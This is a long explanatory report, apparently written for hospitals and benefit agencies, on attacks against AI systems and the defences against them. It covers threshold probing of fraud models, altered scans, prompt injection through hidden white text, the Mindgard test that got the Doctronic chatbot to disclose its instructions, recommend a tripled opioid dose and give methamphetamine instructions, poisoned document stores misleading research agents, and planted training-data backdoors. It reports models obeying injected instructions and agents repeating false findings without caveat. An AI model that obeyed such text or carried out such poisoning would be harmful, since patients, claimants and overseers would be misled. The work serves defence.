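Suppose a simple model starts every claim at −1.5, then adds 1.2 if the bank details changed in the past two weeks, 0.8 if the claimant asks for the maximum amount and 0.9 if other claims share the address. A claim with all three features scores 1.4, or 80%, and goes to an employee because it is above the 60% threshold. If the claimant waits two weeks after changing the bank details before filing, the score falls to 0.2, or 55%, and the system pays the claim.

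A fraud ring can find this out by submitting pairs of claims that differ in one respect and seeing which get paid. Miller reports in *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection* that investigators described rings submitting hundreds of scripted applications, adjusting them after each refusal and moving to call centres when the online route failed. She warns that letters explaining a refusal also help the rings. Her article is commentary and gives no measured case of a ring mapping an AI model's threshold.

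NIST's real-world examples do not directly involve fraud scoring. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, the service in the Californian fraud described earlier, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool the face checks it ran for state unemployment agencies. The attempts used masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. NIST also reports that, of 4,600 samples the phishing detector mentioned earlier had marked uncertain, 100 had been altered. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and there was no sign that they had used gradient calculations. These cases show that criminals adapt to automated checks and that crude methods often work.

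Probing a benefit model is probably harder than probing an image classifier because each query needs a plausible identity and may take days. With the Universal Credit advances model, the claimant learns only whether the request succeeded. An approval by an employee could look much like an automatic one, though a delay might reveal that an employee was involved. Some inputs are also hard to fake, such as earnings that an employer reports separately, and a department can make evasion harder by relying on them.

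### Why evasion is silent

A successful evasion produces an ordinary negative result, such as a normal scan, a routine referral or a low-risk claim. The model may also report high confidence in that result. In Finlayson and colleagues' white-box tests, average confidence on the altered images was 100%, higher than on clean ones. Any check that the installed model is the approved one will pass, because nobody has changed the model.

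Discovering a missed cancer later doesn't show whether the image was altered either. Every image reader misses some cancers, so the hospital will probably record one found a year later as an ordinary miss.

Loughzali and colleagues suggest that compression or transmission faults could cause the same failures by accident. Their control test makes this less likely, because random changes of equal size did no harm. If an investigator compares an image with the original and finds that a faint difference reverses the diagnosis, tampering is a serious possibility.

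### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training adds altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate of a model that reads handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9% on altered images, without losing accuracy on clean ones. However, NIST warns that the method usually lowers accuracy on clean data, and in a NIST presentation Vassilev tells organisations to decide whether that accuracy or resistance to altered inputs matters more to them.

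In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, a small study of skin images, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) report that a defence reduced successful evasions by 58%, lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 12% and made training take 1.8 times as long. They say little about how they tested evasion, so these figures are rough. If the invented hospital's referral system lost 12 percentage points of accuracy, it would make 48 more wrong ratings a day (12% of 400), compared with the eight caused by the manipulation in the earlier example. A hospital with no reason to expect an attack could therefore do more harm with this defence than without it.

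Input checks try to spot altered images before anyone relies on the result. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a check that adds random noise to each image and tests whether the prediction changes. The noise disrupts the attacker's fainter pattern but hardly affects a clean image. Across three kinds of scan, the check caught 94.8% of successful attacks and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. If each of the hospital's 400 daily referrals came with a scan, the check would raise 12 false alarms a day. With one altered scan a week, staff would investigate 84 false alarms for each real attack.

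Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that an attacker could hardly design a change that survives the noise, but they didn't test this. The claim calls for caution because an adaptive attacker knows about the defence and accounts for it when calculating the change. NIST cites one team that got past ten detection methods like this and another that defeated 13 defences. An existing technique produces changes that still work when a camera sees the image from another angle, and it could presumably handle added noise too.

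Loughzali and colleagues tested six defences, and none protected every use of a tokenizer. Three that retrained parts of the system looked strong at first, with AUCs of at least 0.858. When the attackers took the defence into account, their scores fell to about zero on three of the four tokenizers.

Randomised smoothing does offer a mathematical guarantee. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer, which an attacker can't change with alterations below a certain size. The guarantee covers only some inputs, and the noise reduces accuracy. The answer can also be wrong, because the guarantee is only that it won't change. In Loughzali and colleagues' tests, the guarantee held for one tokenizer on at least 98% of images in two collections, but the tokenizer's accuracy was no better than a coin toss.

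A second model can catch an attack if it disagrees with the first. The buyer must pay for another licence and for someone to resolve the disagreements, most of which won't be caused by attacks. A second model helps less if it is similar to the first, because an attack made for one may also work on the other. The noise pattern that Wang and colleagues made for one model cut another's accuracy from 97% to 26%. Buyers should ask whether both products were built on the same public model.

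Protecting the image itself avoids this contest between attack and defence. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that scanners store a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every image at capture, so that any later change can be detected. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports that the CT-GAN team also considered encryption and digital signatures the most effective protection. These measures don't reduce diagnostic accuracy, although replacing old hospital equipment is slow and expensive. They fail if the alteration comes before capture, for example through a patterned sticker on the lens, and there is no equivalent for a claimant who words a form carefully.

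Random human review, which the Department for Work and Pensions already uses for advances, also works for scans if staff check a sample of those the model passed. An attacker can't design an input to avoid random selection, and faint noise doesn't fool a radiologist. The review takes staff time, which depends on the sample size (see the section on monitoring for the calculation). Reviewers will still miss tumours that someone has convincingly edited out of a scan, and claims with plausible false details. To catch those, they need evidence from outside the file, such as a repeat scan or the employer's own records.

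## Hidden instructions and false material in what a language model reads

An attacker may need only one sentence to mislead a language model, whereas misleading an image classifier takes a calculation or a lot of trial and error. This is because a language model receives its instructions and its information in the same form. Prompt injection, in which the model obeys text from an untrusted source, exploits this weakness. The injection is direct if the user types it, and indirect if it is in something the model reads, such as a letter, an email or a web page.

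Indirect injection is the bigger worry for most hospitals and agencies because their staff seldom have a reason to attack the system but constantly give it documents from outsiders. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* lists clinical notes and web pages among the possible carriers of hidden instructions. For tools that retrieve documents or take actions, it rates this risk as often more pressing than poisoned training data. An outsider can also plant false information that the model may repeat, without including any instruction.

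### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Well-written conventional software keeps commands separate from data. When a booking system saves a surname in a database, it sends the programmer's command and the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as data even if it looks like a command. With a language model, software joins the system prompt, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words). The model calculates which token is likely to come next, given everything before it, and repeats that step to produce its answer.

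Developers add markers to separate the operator's instructions from other text, and they train models to give the operator priority. But training only makes models more likely to do so. Nothing in the model's calculation prevents a sentence in a letter from affecting the answer the way the system prompt does. Peter Garraghan, who founded the AI security company Mindgard, describes this in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* as a basic flaw of language models.

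Better markers alone won't solve the problem, because it is partly one of meaning. A referral letter may contain an instruction that the hospital wants the model to take into account, such as "please see this patient within two weeks." A sentence telling the model to rate the patient as routine has much the same grammar. To treat the two differently, the model has to work out who wrote each one, to whom, and with what authority.

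### One letter's path through a hospital

Suppose the invented hospital's referral system uses a language model to read each letter alongside the hospital's guidance and rate it urgent or routine. Someone with access to an outside clinic's letter template adds an instruction to the model, in white text on a white background, on how to rate the letter.

1. **Incoming document.** The letter arrives as a PDF. A clerk who opens it sees an ordinary letter, but the software that extracts the text ignores colour and copies the hidden line with the rest.
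2. **Retrieval.** The system stores the text. When it rates the referral, it fetches the letter and the relevant pages of guidance. The hidden line now looks exactly like the doctor's own words.
3. **Model.** The model receives the system prompt, the guidance and the letter as one sequence. It may disregard the hidden line or follow it.
4. **Output or action.** If it follows the line, it returns "routine", perhaps with a plausible reason drawn from the genuine part of the letter. A model with tools might also book an appointment or send a message.
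5. **Record.** Software files the rating and the reason in the patient's record, where they look like the hospital's own assessment. The model may read them again at the next referral.

Every component has worked as designed, and a check of the model and its settings would find nothing wrong. By the last step, the text also no longer shows where it came from. A doctor who would be wary of a strange remark in an outside letter has less reason to doubt the same content in the hospital's own notes.

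A false page in the document store can alter many decisions, while a hidden line in one letter alters only one. If the model consults that page for a third of the 48 urgent referrals each day and wrongly marks half of those as routine, the page alters eight decisions a day, as many as the manipulation in the earlier example.

### How often injected instructions work

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, measured how models respond to injected instructions. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a problem and asks for treatment over six turns. In half the runs, software added an instruction to the patient's third message, telling the model to recommend something unsuitable. For milder cases, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure, the instruction was tailored to the patient's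 complaint. For the most dangerous, such as thalidomide in pregnancy, it included invented research or guidelines.

The team ran each scenario three times on each of three small commercial models, with and without the injection, which makes 108 runs of each kind. The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the injected runs (94%) and in 4 of the others. At the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety, 75 of the 108 injected conversations still contained it. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times, while GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite never refused. (The paper gives success rates of 91.7% for the most harmful scenarios and 93.3% for the next group. Its own list of scenarios implies that these are the wrong way round, but the difference is small.)

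In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time adding the hidden instruction to the patient's first message. The attack worked in all five runs on both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Five runs per model are enough to show that the attack works, but too few to estimate how often. An attack that succeeds 70% of the time would succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

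These figures come from an experiment in which Lee and colleagues assumed that malicious code, such as a compromised browser extension, was already rewriting the patient's messages on their way to the model. An attacker who can only send a letter has less control over what the model reads and when. The experiment also had no clinician to catch a bad answer.

Images can also contain hidden text. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) asked four general-purpose models to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including CT scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. They then repeated the task with an instruction to ignore the tumour, placed in the accompanying text, on the image itself or on the image shown just before it. The table gives the share of tumours each model missed.

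| Model | No injection | With injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The first column shows that these 2024 models were poor at the task even without an attacker, so we can learn little from the study about software built and authorised for reading scans. But the attack needs little skill, because the attacker only had to write on the picture, whereas the faint noise described in the previous section takes a calculation on a model's weights. Tiny or faint writing, which a person would probably overlook, worked about as well as more visible writing on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint writing worked much less well on the two Claude models. The version that used the preceding image was generally weaker, but it still matters to a hospital that sends scans in batches, because one patient's file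 could affect the next patient's result.

Both studies tested models that now have successors, and developers train new models to resist injection, so a risk assessment should not use any of these percentages as a current rate. A buyer should ask for results on the version it will run, with the supplier's own prompt and filters in place, and ask who wrote the attacks. A low success rate against a fixed list of old attacks is weak evidence that a system will resist an attacker who can keep trying.

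### False documents and false datasets

Retrieval should make a model more accurate, because the model can draw on the hospital's current guidance as well as its training. Its accuracy then depends on the store of material it retrieves from. Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, studied stores that accept contributions from users or automatic feeds. They added false pairs of chest X-rays and reports, designed so that the software would retrieve them and the image and report would subtly contradict each other.

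Their measure was F1, which combines how many findings a model misses with how many it wrongly reports, so that 100 is perfect. With the strongest mix of false images and text, the F1 of LLaVA-Med, a medical model, fell from 58.0 to 47.1 on one collection of X-rays, and that of Qwen-VL fell from 75.5 to 68.2 on a second collection. False text alone did less damage, and false images alone did none (both scores rose by about a point). The models were small, and their scores were mediocre even without poisoning. The result still matters because a fall of seven to eleven points looks like ordinary poor performance, so users would be unlikely to report it.

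Reading through the store is a weak check for false texts. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two doctoral candidates in medicine looked for false texts among 200 medical ones. They were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered both by missing false texts and by suspecting genuine ones. Their average was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were false and 0.09 when only two were. Part of that drop occurs because wrong suspicions lower F1 more when there are fewer false texts to find. A reader who found both false texts but also suspected ten genuine ones would score only 0.29. But a hospital would have the same difficulty, and the attack in the paper's main experiments used less than 1% false texts. The test had only two volunteers, and specialists in the exact subject might do better.

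AI agents that fetch their own data have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah, July 2026) reports what happens when an agent looking for evidence finds a doctored dataset on a public site. One of its five topics was how the rate at which Philadelphia police stop Black drivers has changed, a question a city government might ask. The genuine data ended in mid-2018 and showed a roughly steady rate. The researchers extended a copy to the end of 2024 with invented records that showed a rise or a fall, and added a misleading description. The file had more than four million rows. They kept the false datasets in private repositories that the agents could search as if they were public.

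Three agents received a research question that didn't mention any dataset. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). Across 450 runs, the agents downloaded the false dataset 84% of the time. In 49.6% of all runs, the false findings reached the final report with no caveat. This happened least often with Codex, at 31%, compared with 55% for Claude Code and 62% for Gemini CLI.

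The agents flagged a problem in 27 of 450 runs (6%), and no combination of agent and prompt got above 14%. In 23 of those 27 runs, the agent attributed the problem to a mistake in method or reporting. Agents suggested that someone had manipulated the data in only four runs. One agent wrongly described the false dataset as pre-registered, and others questioned the genuine data because of criticisms in the false description.

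Asking the agents for a more critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61% to 27%, but mostly because the agents more often failed to download the false dataset or dropped it as unsuited to the question. They were no better at recognising it as false. An agency that tells its agent to "be critical" may therefore get better results, but not when the false dataset fits the question.

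These were social questions without settled answers, and Gyevnár and colleagues point out that agents might have firmer expectations in medicine or natural science. However, the results come from 2026 models. The dataset also contains no hidden instructions, so training a model to ignore suspicious commands would not help.

### The Doctronic case

Doctronic is a New York company that offers the public medical advice from a chatbot and video visits with its own doctors. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules so that a company can test an AI product. On 6 January 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce announced a pilot in which Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026).

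The pilot covers renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a letter to the state's medical licensing board, describes three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each renewal soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample.

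Three days after the announcement, Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, began examining Doctronic's public chatbot. Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how the testers got the chatbot to disclose about 60 pages of its standing instructions, and then to treat invented official notices as updates to those instructions. This was direct injection, since the testers typed everything themselves. The chatbot then repeated a false claim that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and gave instructions for making the drug.

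In the example most relevant to a hospital, an invented notice from a regulator that doesn't exist set the standard starting dose of the opioid OxyContin at 30 mg every 12 hours. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* describes this as triple the typical level for most adults. A tester posing as a patient with back pain then asked for the standard dose and requested a video consultation. Doctronic's software writes a clinical note for the doctor before such a visit, and the note recommended the tripled dose as if it were the AI's own assessment, with no sign that the patient had supplied the figure.

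The altered dose also remained after the conversation ended. Doctronic stores the note and adds it, as medical history, to the chatbot's instructions in that user's later chats. Mindgard found the false dose in those instructions in a new chat, without repeating the attack. A user could delete the original conversation and leave only the note, which looks like the system's own conclusion.

Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January. Two days later, Mindgard received an automatic message that the support request was closed. It replied on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. Doctronic's system closed the request again on 29 January, and Mindgard published its report on 3 March.

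Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle told MedCity News that the Utah system is "structurally different" from the one Mindgard tested. Pavelle said it identifies the medicine from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside clinical databases. It works from a fixed list of 190 medicines and sends unusual cases to a doctor. Pavelle told Axios that all of Doctronic's programmes exclude controlled substances such as OxyContin, whatever appears in a chat or a note.

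The state responded similarly. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledges the Mindgard report and says the pilot's safeguards protect "typical users" from harm caused by the chatbot's weaknesses. About three months into the pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. On 20 April, 11 of the medical licensing board's 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal.

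Mindgard showed that a patient could put a false treatment standard into a note that a doctor would receive as a professional summary, and that the false standard could reappear in later chats. It did not show that any doctor accepted the false OxyContin dose. Nobody issued a prescription, no other patient's care changed, and the testers did not access the Utah system. OxyContin was a poor example of practical danger if Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, as Pavelle says. A false dose of an ordinary medicine would be a better test.

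Pavelle said the results came from a single session. That fits Mindgard's statement that it didn't change the system for anyone else, but it doesn't explain the finding that the note carried over into the same user's next chat. Garraghan told MedCity News that Mindgard could neither prove nor disprove that the pilot runs on a separate system. If the pilot works as Pavelle describes, ordinary software and the patient's records fix the drug and dose, and no conversation can change them, which is a good defence. An independent test of the pilot would show whether it works that way.

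The first phase alone can't show what happens when someone lies to the AI skilfully, because doctors are comparing its decisions with their own for people who want their usual tablets. A high rate of agreement shows that the system handles honest patients well. Utah should want an adversarial test before the second phase, when doctors check prescriptions after they have gone out. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists four AI pilots in the state, including Doctronic's, so the same gap could affect three other companies.

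### Filters, labels and second opinions

An input filter scans text for likely injections before the model reads it. Filters stop careless and familiar attacks, and a hospital can add one without changing the model. Attackers can often get past them by rewording, because the same request can be written in so many ways. A strict filter also blocks genuine letters, and the section on monitoring covers the harm from those false alarms.

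In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, according to NIST, shows no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which contains the proof, adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved.

It starts from the prompts that a policy forbids. There are infinitely many, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding harmless words. For any large number *n*, only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt. The statement "every program that prints this prompt is longer than *n* bits" is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

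Suppose a checker could prove the statement for a forbidden prompt. A program could then search through all the prompts and possible proofs until it found a prompt with such a proof, and print that prompt. The program would need about log₂ *n* bits to write down *n*, plus a fixed amount for the search. If *n* is a million, log₂ *n* is about 20. The program would be much shorter than *n*, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore can't prove the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many. A second theorem applies similar reasoning to real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length.

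Vassilev's argument doesn't fully support the conclusion that some adversarial prompts will get past any policy. It relies on a statement about the length of a program that the checker can't prove, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing anything about that length. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would also stop every referral. Experience better supports the practical conclusion that some attacks will get past any useful filter. Such a filter has to let through ordinary language, which is ambiguous, and Vassilev cites a 2025 study in which prompt attacks on agents succeeded almost every time.

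The proof includes neither a method for finding a prompt that works nor a success rate that defenders could use. NIST advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails as they find them, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. A buyer therefore needs to treat a filter as a service to pay for every year, with a named person responsible for updates.

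Operators can also label untrusted text. They can have the software put markers around a retrieved letter, and use the system prompt to tell the model to treat the contents as information and not follow instructions inside them. This takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the label is only more text in the model's input, so it depends on the same training that injection defeats. Clusmann and colleagues tested a related defense, an added instruction to answer ethically, which cut the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28% but had no significant effect on the other three models. Labels don't protect against a false guideline in the hospital's own document store, because the system is meant to rely on the guidance it retrieves.

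A hospital can keep hidden text in letters, such as white text on a white background, from reaching the language model by using software that turns each page into an image and reads back only the visible text. Comparing the result with the text in the original file also shows which letters contained hidden text, which very few legitimate letters should. An attacker can still write the instruction in plain view, but then a clerk or doctor might see it.

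A second model can check the first, but it helps little if it misses the same things. Clusmann and colleagues gave a second copy of each model the same image, told it to look for malicious content and let it correct the first answer. This made no significant difference for three of the four models. Gyevnár and colleagues had better results with three different models, whose agents rarely flagged the same runs. Counting a dataset as suspect if any of the three flagged it therefore raised detection from 31% to 72% among agents told to act as rigorous scientists.

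Checking where the data came from produced the best result in their study. The researchers gave the agents a five-part audit covering whether credible papers cited the dataset, how widely people used it, whether simple statistics looked odd, whether it agreed with related datasets, and whether someone might have manipulated it. With the audit, none of the 150 runs ended in a false finding without a caveat, and the agents flagged the problem in 77%. The audit wrongly rejected genuine datasets in three runs. Disagreement with related datasets was by far the strongest warning sign. The false datasets were not designed to pass this audit, so a forger who knew about it would presumably do better, especially since download counts are easy to fake.

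A hospital can apply the same principle more simply to its document store. Software can compare the stored copy of national guidance with the official published version every night. Local policies have no outside version to check against, so each needs a named owner who approves every change. Letters from outside the hospital should go in a separate store that the system never searches for guidance.

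### Limiting what the model can do

Some injections will get through, so the system's permissions matter more than the quality of its filter. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) published guidance on AI agents jointly with the US National Security Agency and counterpart agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The law firm Reed Smith summarises the advice as least privilege (giving a system only the access its task requires), access that grows in stages, filters on inputs, a list of approved outside tools, and human involvement where the risk is higher. Reed Smith also mentions requiring several agents to agree before an action goes ahead, which gives less protection if they all run on the same model.

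For the invented referral system, least privilege would let the model read one letter and the approved guidance, and write one rating for one patient. It couldn't open other patients' records, send messages or edit the guidance. Each referral would start a fresh session, so nothing in one letter could affect the next. The software would accept only "urgent" or "routine" as an answer, and would store any explanation labelled as machine-written, with a link to the letter. A hidden instruction could then cause at most one wrong rating. If the model could also edit the guidance, one letter could cause thousands of wrong ratings.

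The discharge assistant from the first section needs more access, because it proposes changes to medication lists. The Utah design, as Pavelle describes it, is worth copying. The model can suggest continuing a medicine, but ordinary software takes the name and dose from the prescribing record and rejects anything that doesn't match. A new drug or a changed dose goes to a clinician. Permissions should also be easy to withdraw, since staff may need to halt an agent quickly.

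These limits don't protect the rating itself, which is the one thing the referral system must be able to produce. The remaining safeguard is human approval, which only helps if the clinician sees the affected ratings. The manipulation in the running example turns urgent patients into routine ones, so a clinician who approved only urgent ratings, because those use up scarce appointments, would never see these patients. Checking all 352 routine ratings a day, at a minute each, would take nearly six hours.

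A better rule uses information that the model doesn't control. Suppose the referral form has a separate field for the family doctor's view of the urgency, doctors request "urgent" for 70 patients a day, and the model normally agrees on 48 of them. A clinician who reviews only the disagreements would normally have 22 cases a day. The manipulation would raise that to 30, including all eight altered cases, and reviewing the 30 would take half an hour.

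This works only if the clinician reads the original letter, because a summary by the same model could support the wrong rating. Doctronic's doctors faced the same problem with the note in the Mindgard test. According to the chatbot's instructions, a doctor is available within 10 to 15 minutes of a booking, which leaves little time to ask where a dose came from. If the screen showed the source beside each figure, a reviewer could see at once that a tripled dose was based only on something the patient had typed.

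## Poisoned training data, planted triggers and the tests for them

Data poisoning changes the model itself, through the examples it learns from, whereas altered inputs, hidden instructions and false documents work on a model that nobody has tampered with. Deleting the bad examples after training doesn't repair the model, because it has already learned from them.

### How a model learns a false rule

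During training, software compares the model's answer to each example with the recorded answer, or label, and adjusts the weights to shrink the difference. The software doesn't check whether the label is correct. Suppose an insider at the invented hospital adds 100 letters to the referral model's training data. Each letter describes urgent symptoms but contains a certain rare phrase and is labeled "routine". The model can reduce its errors by treating the phrase as a sign of low urgency, and the phrase becomes the trigger of a backdoor.

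A simple scoring model shows why poisoning can leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Suppose the model, like the fraud model described earlier, adds up a weight for each phrase in a letter and converts the total into a probability that the letter is urgent. An urgent letter scores 2, or 88%. If poisoning has given the trigger phrase a weight of −4, adding the phrase to the same letter lowers its score to −2, or 12%. The weight does not affect the scores of letters without the phrase.

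Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse at anything else. In a medical example from *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) added a small white square to 1% of a set of chest X-rays (about 47 of 4,708) and changed their labels from pneumonia to normal. The trained models misclassified 98.9% of new pneumonia images that had the square. Their accuracy on unmarked images was 86.9%, compared with 86.6% for models trained without the poisoned images.

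An attacker can poison training data by subtly altering an image and leaving its correct label in place, which Zhao and colleagues call a clean-label attack. A doctor who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

The trigger doesn't have to be an odd word or mark. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained models to write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up, with no special wording in the prompt. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) is about backdoors that respond to who is speaking. It also cites backdoors triggered by a set of fragments scattered across a conversation, and one activated by fine-tuning the model. A hospital could test a model with a backdoor of this last kind on delivery, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on the hospital's notes. Buyers should therefore repeat their acceptance tests after any local fine-tuning.

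Filters that scan prompts for hidden instructions are little help against triggers. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) found that these filters almost never flagged triggers that were ordinary words, such as "freedom" or "tasty".

### Public web data

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a large language model on text from the web, where anyone can publish. Earlier research assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be a huge amount for a large model.

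*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested this assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

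The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Under the old assumption that an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, the attack would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution. Ordinary text also almost never contains the trigger, so training on clean documents probably does little to weaken the association. In a related experiment, further training on clean text did weaken a backdoor, but slowly.

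The planted behaviour was producing gibberish, which is simple to learn and easy to notice. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could teach a model a subtle policy, such as playing down certain patients' symptoms. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters, but size alone is unlikely to protect them. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* examined 24 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily.

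In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in the Pile, a popular training dataset (summarised by the US patient-safety agency, AHRQ, in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 false articles containing vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. NYU Langone, the hospital where part of the team works, says the most popular open-source benchmarks couldn't detect the poisoned models.

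The models learned false medicine from the poisoned data, and standard tests missed it, though the 4.8% increase is modest and 2,000 articles is eight times the number in the gibberish experiment. The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of its alarms were correct. A hospital could run such a filter without knowing where an error came from, but it would do little for the referral system, because "routine" isn't a medical claim that anyone can look up.

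Developers filter web text before training on it, mostly for quality. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested such filtering on text from Poison Fountain, a project by opponents of AI that supplies material meant to spoil training data. A widely used quality filter rated 42.6% of the text worth keeping, compared with 11.2% of English pages from a raw web crawl. Raw crawls contain a lot of junk, so exceeding 11.2% is easy, but the filter favors fluent writing whether or not it is true. The study also ran published sets of poisoned examples through several filters, which kept them about as often as their clean counterparts, to within 6.4 percentage points.

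Propaganda is already in the archives that developers use. Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, had stored about 40,000 English-language items from the pro-Russian Pravda network by November 2025, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). That is about 160 times as many as the 250 documents in the experiment. But the items had no known trigger, and developers may not have kept them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) offers a way to measure how much planted text survives collection and filtering.

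### A hospital's or agency's own training data

Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples than pretraining, so each one matters more. The examples come from the hospital's own records, from outside clinics that send it letters, and sometimes from contractors who label the data. Souly and colleagues repeated their experiment with fine-tuning, training models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

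A benefits agency can also poison its own model without an intruder. The Universal Credit advances model learns from the outcomes of past advances, so a fraud that nobody caught could enter the training data as an honest claim. A fraud ring that got enough similar claims paid could, in principle, cause the next version of the model to classify them as honest. The random sample of requests that staff review helps because it supplies some labels that the model's choices didn't influence.

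In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on real patient notes. They trained some copies on normal answers and others on answers that discouraged vaccination or recommended dangerous drug combinations or needless tests. The table shows how often two of the models then gave each kind of advice.

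| Advice | GPT-4o, clean data | GPT-4o, poisoned data | Llama-3.3 70B, clean data | Llama-3.3 70B, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Recommends a dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| Recommends an MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

The GPT-4o model poisoned to recommend dangerous drugs scored 80.2% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8% for its clean counterpart. Yang and colleagues conclude that the attack barely affects benchmark scores. That is mostly right, but the poisoned model scored 6.5 points lower than the clean one on another benchmark, PubMedQA, and chance would not easily explain a drop that large. A buyer without a clean copy for comparison wouldn't notice even that drop.

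The models in the table learned entirely from poisoned answers, and the effect was weaker when the researchers mixed in clean ones. Souly and colleagues found that the share of poisoned data hardly mattered, but their attack used a trigger, which probably explains the difference. Clean examples don't train a model on what to do when the trigger appears. When there is no trigger, as in the table, clean and poisoned examples give opposite answers to the same kind of question, so the clean ones counteract the poisoned ones. An attack without a trigger is also easier to find, since a hospital that asked this GPT-4o about vaccines for ten patients would see the problem at once.

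Selecting only the "best" training examples can increase the share that are poisoned. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) mixed 100 specially written harmful examples with 1,900 clean ones and applied automatic quality selection. When the selection discarded half the data, every poisoned example stayed. When it discarded 90%, more than 90 of the poisoned examples were among the 200 left, which raised the poisoned share from 5% to more than 45%.

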